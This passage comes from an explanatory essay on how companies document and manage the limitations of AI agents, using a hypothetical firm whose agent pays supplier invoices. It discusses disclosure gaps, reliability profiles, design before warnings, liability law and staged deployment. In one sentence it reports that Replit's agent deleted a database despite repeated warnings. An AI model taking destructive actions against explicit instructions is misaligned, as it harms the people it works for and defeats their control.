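Eight of the 45 kinds of information concerned safety, evaluation and social impact, which makes 240 entries for the 30 agents. The researchers found nothing public for 135 of these entries (56%), compared with 17% of entries across the whole index. Business platforms, which a company like Marlow would probably buy from, had the highest share of empty safety entries, at 66%. Claude Code was the only agent with information in all eight categories.

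A developer with an empty entry may still have run tests. The researchers used only public information, and a platform might give its customers test results under a contract. They asked every company to correct its entries, but only four of the 30 gave substantive comments. The index is also almost a year old, and some developers have probably published more since. Still, the index shows that an outsider could rarely check an agent's safety from public documents.

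In the University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds*, Leon Staufer says many developers "tick the AI safety box" by describing the language model while disclosing little about the agent built on it. The AI Agent Index's *Further Details* adds that responsibility is spread among the model's developer, the agent's builder and the organisation that deploys it, so no single one is clearly accountable. The model's developer has never seen the supplier database at Marlow, which in turn has never seen the training data.

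### What a good record makes possible

A documented limitation is most useful when it includes a specific condition and a response. Marlow's staff can add a check after reading "We have never tested invoices in Polish, so the software sends them to a clerk," but they can't act on "The agent may misread invoices." The analyst can also see from the statement about Polish invoices that the estimate of 20 wrong payments a year doesn't cover them.

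*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to write such conditions precisely. A profile is a claim that a particular deployment works reliably within four boundaries: how much the agent does without approval, where it operates, which actions it may take, and which controls contain it. The profile also records the evidence, any minimum standards the agent must meet, an expiry date, and the changes that would void the claim earlier. For Marlow, those changes would include a new model or a second bank account.

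Hsu and colleagues attach the profile to a deployment because a vendor's documents describe what a product can do, while the customer's settings determine what it can reach. An outsider can then try to prove the profile's claim false. The claim fails if the profile lists a $10,000 limit but the bank's settings have none, or if the logs show that clerks approve everything automatically. The proposal is a working draft for banks, whose US regulators excluded agents from their model-risk guidance in April 2026.

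The proposal has separate levels for what a company asserts, what it has tested in its own systems and what an independent assessor has verified. Marlow should mark its own entries the same way, because a description of a safeguard is weak evidence that the safeguard works. *AgentStripes* (Naik, Poudel and colleagues, 2026) presents a rating system for agents in which documentation is the lowest grade of evidence. An agent needs evidence from actual runs to get more than two of the seven "stripes".

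The researchers tried the system on 30 public code repositories, using only code and documents. Seventeen agents received one stripe and one received two. The other 12 had no definite level because the AI models acting as judges had not seen the necessary files. When the researchers changed which evidence the judges saw, only 11 of 22 levels stayed the same. The system is not yet validated, but this result is a reason for caution when judging an agent from only some of its documents.

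Dated records also help after something goes wrong. If Marlow wrote in March that it had not tested Polish invoices and the agent misdirected one in June, investigators could see that Marlow knew about the gap and ask what it did in the meantime. Without the record, managers might honestly misremember what they knew.

Finally, a record can make missing estimates visible. *AGENT-O* (2026), a structured agent card for healthcare, lets a computer search for gaps in reporting. Marlow could do this with a spreadsheet that has a row for each of its 40 scenarios and columns for likelihood, magnitude and evidence. If 15 likelihood cells were marked "unknown", the managers would see at once how much of the total depended on the other 25.

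### "May pay the wrong account"

Suppose the agent's supplier states in its documents that "the agent may pay the wrong account." That statement is true whether the agent makes one wrong payment a year or 200. If each wrong payment costs $3,800, the annual cost would be $3,800 in the first case and $760,000 in the second.

Marlow learns almost nothing about the rate from the sentence, because a cautious supplier would write it whether the rate was high or low. By Bayes' theorem, evidence changes the odds between two possibilities only if it is more likely under one than the other. "The agent made 20 wrong payments in a replay of 200,000 tasks" would change Marlow's odds, because that result would be very unlikely if the true rate were one a year.

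A list of known limitations also omits those that nobody has found, which can cause most of the harm. Suppose the agent has 20 separate faults, each of which causes a wrong payment once in 10,000 tasks. In 3,000 representative tests, each fault has a 74% chance of never appearing, so Marlow's testers would probably find about five and miss about 15. Even if engineers fixed every fault on the list, the missed ones would cause about 300 wrong payments a year. A longer list may therefore reflect more testing rather than a more dangerous agent.

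Third parties get little protection from documents they never see. The supplier that misses its payroll has no reason to read a system card for Marlow's agent, and may not know that an agent handles its invoices. Even if Marlow notified every supplier, one that depends on its orders could hardly refuse to let the agent handle its invoices. Marlow can still help suppliers, for example by giving them a phone number for reporting a missing payment and promising to answer the same day. NIST's framework includes a way for affected people to report problems and appeal outcomes.

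The warning that a genuine address may hide a fraudster only helps if the clerk who reads it also acts on it. If she has 80 changes of bank details to review before five o'clock, she may approve them all, and the agent would then cause as much harm as if nobody had written the warning.

### Design before warnings

ISO 12100, the international standard on machine safety, has designers reduce risk first through inherently safe design, then through safeguards, and last through information for users, such as warnings (Keyence, *3-step Method*). An earlier version of the standard explains that safety built into the machine's own characteristics is likely to last, while even good safeguards can fail or be bypassed, and users may not follow information (ISO, 2003).

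The EU applies the same order to AI in Article 9 of the AI Act. Providers of high-risk systems must first eliminate or reduce risks through design as far as is technically feasible. They must then add controls for the risks they cannot eliminate, and give deployers information and, where appropriate, training.

At Marlow, removing the agent's permission to change bank details is a design measure. Software that blocks payments to a new account until a clerk records a phone call is a safeguard. A memo asking clerks to make that call is information.

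A measure can prevent much more harm when software enforces it than when a memo asks for it, as an invented calculation shows. The estimates from Marlow's experts implied an average of 0.061 large frauds a year, and phone calls would prevent 90% of them. If the software enforces the calls, the rate falls to about 0.006. If clerks follow the memo only half the time, the rate falls to about 0.034, which is more than five times the rate with enforcement. The difference would be greater if clerks mostly skipped the call when an email looked convincing.

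The machine-safety rule applies only partly to agents. ISO (2010) does not cover damage to property or the environment, and it does not cover misdirected payments either. A designer can enclose a saw's blade without making the saw useless, but an agent's ability to write freely is both its hazard and the reason for using it. Marlow can't prevent every harmful sentence by design and still have an agent that answers unexpected questions.

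The reasons behind the order still apply, perhaps more strongly. A person using a saw can see the blade and has reason to be careful, because they are the one who would be injured. With an agent, a user who ignores the warning may lose nothing while a supplier bears the loss. The agent may also fail to follow written instructions, as Replit's did when it deleted a database despite repeated warnings.

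### Warnings in product liability law

American lawyers have argued over a similar question, whether a product with an adequate warning can still have a defective design. The American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and scholars, publishes summaries of the law called Restatements, which courts may choose to follow. Under its older summary, a seller could assume that people would read and heed a warning, and a product that was safe if they did was not defective.

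The newer one, the *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability*, takes the opposite position in comment *l* to section 2. If a safer design is reasonable and would remove the risk, the manufacturer must generally adopt it instead of relying on a warning that leaves much of the risk. Moore and Lewis (2021), in *Remove Child Before Washing*, quote its conclusion: "Warnings are not, however, a substitute for the provision of a reasonably safe design." If no reasonable alternative design exists, adequate instructions and warnings are normally enough.

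Not all courts follow this. In *Hickerson v. Yamaha*, a federal appeals court applying South Carolina law held that an adequate warning on a jet ski defeated the claim that its design was defective. Moore and Lewis point out that the court did not discuss an earlier South Carolina decision that had adopted the newer Restatement's test for design defects. In Texas, a man was injured when he mounted a 16-inch tyre on a 16.5-inch rim. He had seen a prominent warning that pictured an exploding tyre throwing a person into the air, according to FindLaw's *New Warnings About Product Liability*. The state's supreme court still allowed him to recover damages, because the manufacturer could have used a safer design that its competitors had already adopted.

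European law also limits how far documentation can protect a manufacturer from liability. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) makes manufacturers liable for defective products, including software, that reach the market after 8 December 2026. Instructions are only one of the circumstances that courts consider, and a manufacturer cannot exclude its liability to an injured person by contract. Genorma's *Reinforced role of European standards in the context of the new Directive* adds that a warning is not enough to make an otherwise defective product safe.

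None of this determines who would pay for Marlow's mistakes. Under the directive, only natural persons can claim compensation, and only for injury, damage to property that is not exclusively for professional use, and the loss of non-professional data. A company that misses its payroll because of a wrong payment would have to rely on its contract or other law. Marlow also uses the agent rather than selling it, so it is not in a manufacturer's position.

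Comment *l* is more useful to Marlow as a way to question a proposed warning. For each limitation on its list, Marlow can ask whether a reasonable change would remove the risk. Such a change exists for Polish invoices, because the software can send them to a clerk. If Marlow only warned staff about these invoices, it would leave in place a risk that it could easily remove. There may be no such change for an agent that writes its own emails, and a warning plus human review may be the best option.

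### Whether people read and follow warnings

Moore and Lewis report that consumers tend to disregard the warnings in product manuals. One reason is that manuals contain so many warnings, some of them obvious, that readers pay less attention to the rest. A developer that lists 60 limitations in no particular order may therefore protect users less than one that lists only the six that matter most.

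Experiments with web browsers suggest that the form of a warning also matters. In *You've Been Warned*, Egelman, Cranor and Hong (2008) sent simulated phishing emails to 60 people in a laboratory. When the browser blocked the fake site and made people choose what to do, 79% heeded the warning, but only one person heeded a warning that they could simply ignore.

Warnings that interrupt people can also lose their effect. In *Alice in Warningland*, Akhawe and Felt (2013) studied more than 25 million browser warnings in real use. Chrome users continued past about a quarter of malware and phishing warnings, but 70% of warnings about faulty security certificates. Certificate warnings often appear on legitimate sites, which may have taught people to ignore them.

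Both studies are old and concern people browsing the web, so Marlow can't use 79% as the rate at which its clerks will heed a warning. But they support putting a warning on the payment screen, where it can stop the payment, instead of on page 30 of a manual. They also suggest keeping warnings rare. Marlow can use its test forgeries to measure how often its own clerk makes the call.

### An honest record or permission to proceed

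There is a good case for documenting limitations where no method of estimation exists. If a rule required a likelihood for every harm, Marlow's analyst would have to invent one for false accusations. Writing "unknown" is better, because a reader might take an invented "0.01%" for a measurement. Listing specific weaknesses also helps critics check a company's claims. Anthropic, for example, admitted that much of its argument depends on its models lacking strong covert capabilities, so reviewers knew what to examine. Finally, requiring companies to measure every risk before deploying anything would rule out many uses that could do little damage.

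MEASURE 1.1 in NIST's framework covers recording unmeasured risks. NIST also says that being unable to measure a risk does not imply that an AI system poses "either a high or low risk". Marlow's analyst therefore can't treat a missing estimate as reassurance, nor can a critic treat it as proof of danger.

In practice, though, the two mistakes are not equally likely. The list's readers will usually be the managers who want the agent, and a completed form can feel to them like a completed assessment. NIST warns that people may assume AI systems work well in all settings. People who assume this can easily read "unknown" as "probably fine" and treat the record as permission to proceed. A company may even prefer vague limitations, because a line such as "may pay the wrong account" lets it claim afterwards that it gave a warning, whatever happens.

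Under MEASURE 2.6 of NIST's framework, the organisation demonstrates that the system is safe and that its remaining risk does not exceed what the organisation has decided to tolerate. If Marlow records that it can't measure the risk of false accusations, it satisfies MEASURE 1.1. To meet MEASURE 2.6, it still has to show by some other means that the risk is tolerable, for instance by limiting how bad the worst outcome can be. The framework is voluntary, but an insurer or a supplier can ask whether Marlow has done this.

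### When no estimate is possible

Marlow's analyst should first say that there is no estimate: "We do not know how often the agent would wrongly accuse a supplier of fraud. Our experts' answers range from never to once a week, and we have no records to choose between them." The analyst should repeat these words in the summary that managers read. If the summary needs a rating, the analyst should enter "unknown" rather than leave it blank, because software that averages the ratings or sorts them by colour may treat a blank as zero.

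The analyst should next name the evidence that would produce an estimate and how much time and money it would take to gather. Marlow could have the agent draft replies to 300 old disputes and pay two clerks to read them. If that takes a week, the managers have little excuse for deciding without it. But if the evidence could come only from years of use, they know they will have to decide without an estimate. The analyst should also say which result would change the decision, since a test that couldn't change it isn't worth running.

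Marlow can then narrow the agent's permissions until the worst case is tolerable, however likely it is. Suppose the agent may offer suppliers credits to settle disputes, up to $100 each and $2,000 a month in total. Even if every credit is a mistake, Marlow will lose at most $24,000 a year. These limits don't prevent a false accusation of fraud, whose risk nobody knew how to estimate, so Marlow could also make the agent choose from ten approved replies that don't mention fraud. The agent might still choose the wrong reply, but it could no longer write the accusation.

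If Marlow needs the agent to write freely, it can release it in stages and decide beforehand when to stop:

| Stage | What the agent may do | Condition for the next stage | Reason to stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Draft replies that a clerk reads and sends | 300 drafts without a serious error | The clerks miss errors planted to test them |
| 2 | Send replies in disputes under $1,000 | 300 disputes without a serious error, each followed for 60 days | Any false accusation or unauthorised promise |
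| 3 | Send replies in disputes under $10,000 | Managers review the evidence before any further extension | The same, or any change of model |

By the rule of three, 300 disputes without a serious error support an upper bound of 1% on the serious error rate. But an agent that makes a serious error once in 1,000 disputes has a 26% chance of making at least one in 300, so if Marlow stops at the first error, it would stop a fairly good agent about a quarter of the time. Marlow may accept that when the error is an accusation of fraud, but allow two or three cases of clumsy wording before stopping. It should set these thresholds in advance.

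If the agent settles ten disputes a day and suppliers take 30 days to complain, it will settle 300 more before Marlow hears about the first mistake. Each dispute in the second stage therefore needs 60 days of follow-up before the agent gets more freedom. Drafts from the first stage are also weaker evidence than they seem, because suppliers may raise other kinds of dispute once they can argue with the agent directly.

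Someone must have the authority and the means to stop the agent. Under NIST's MANAGE 2.4, organisations assign responsibility for deactivating a system that behaves inconsistently with its intended use. They also need a plan for stopping it. If Marlow switches its agent off halfway through a dispute, the agent may already have made the supplier a promise that no employee knows about.

Sometimes the right decision is not to deploy. NIST says that if severe harm is occurring, significant harm is imminent or catastrophic risks are present, development and deployment should stop safely until people can manage the risks sufficiently. For harms it can't estimate, Marlow could adopt a stricter rule and not deploy the agent if the worst case would be intolerable and no limit can reliably prevent it. The rule should cover suppliers' losses as well as Marlow's, particularly losses that money can't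 repair.

Marlow should also compare the agent with the alternative, as NIST's MANAGE 2.1 suggests. If clerks would spend 15 minutes on each of 2,500 disputes a year, at $40 an hour, the agent could save Marlow at most $25,000 a year in clerks' time. The managers might reasonably give up that saving and keep the clerks rather than accept an unknown chance of ruining a supplier's reputation.
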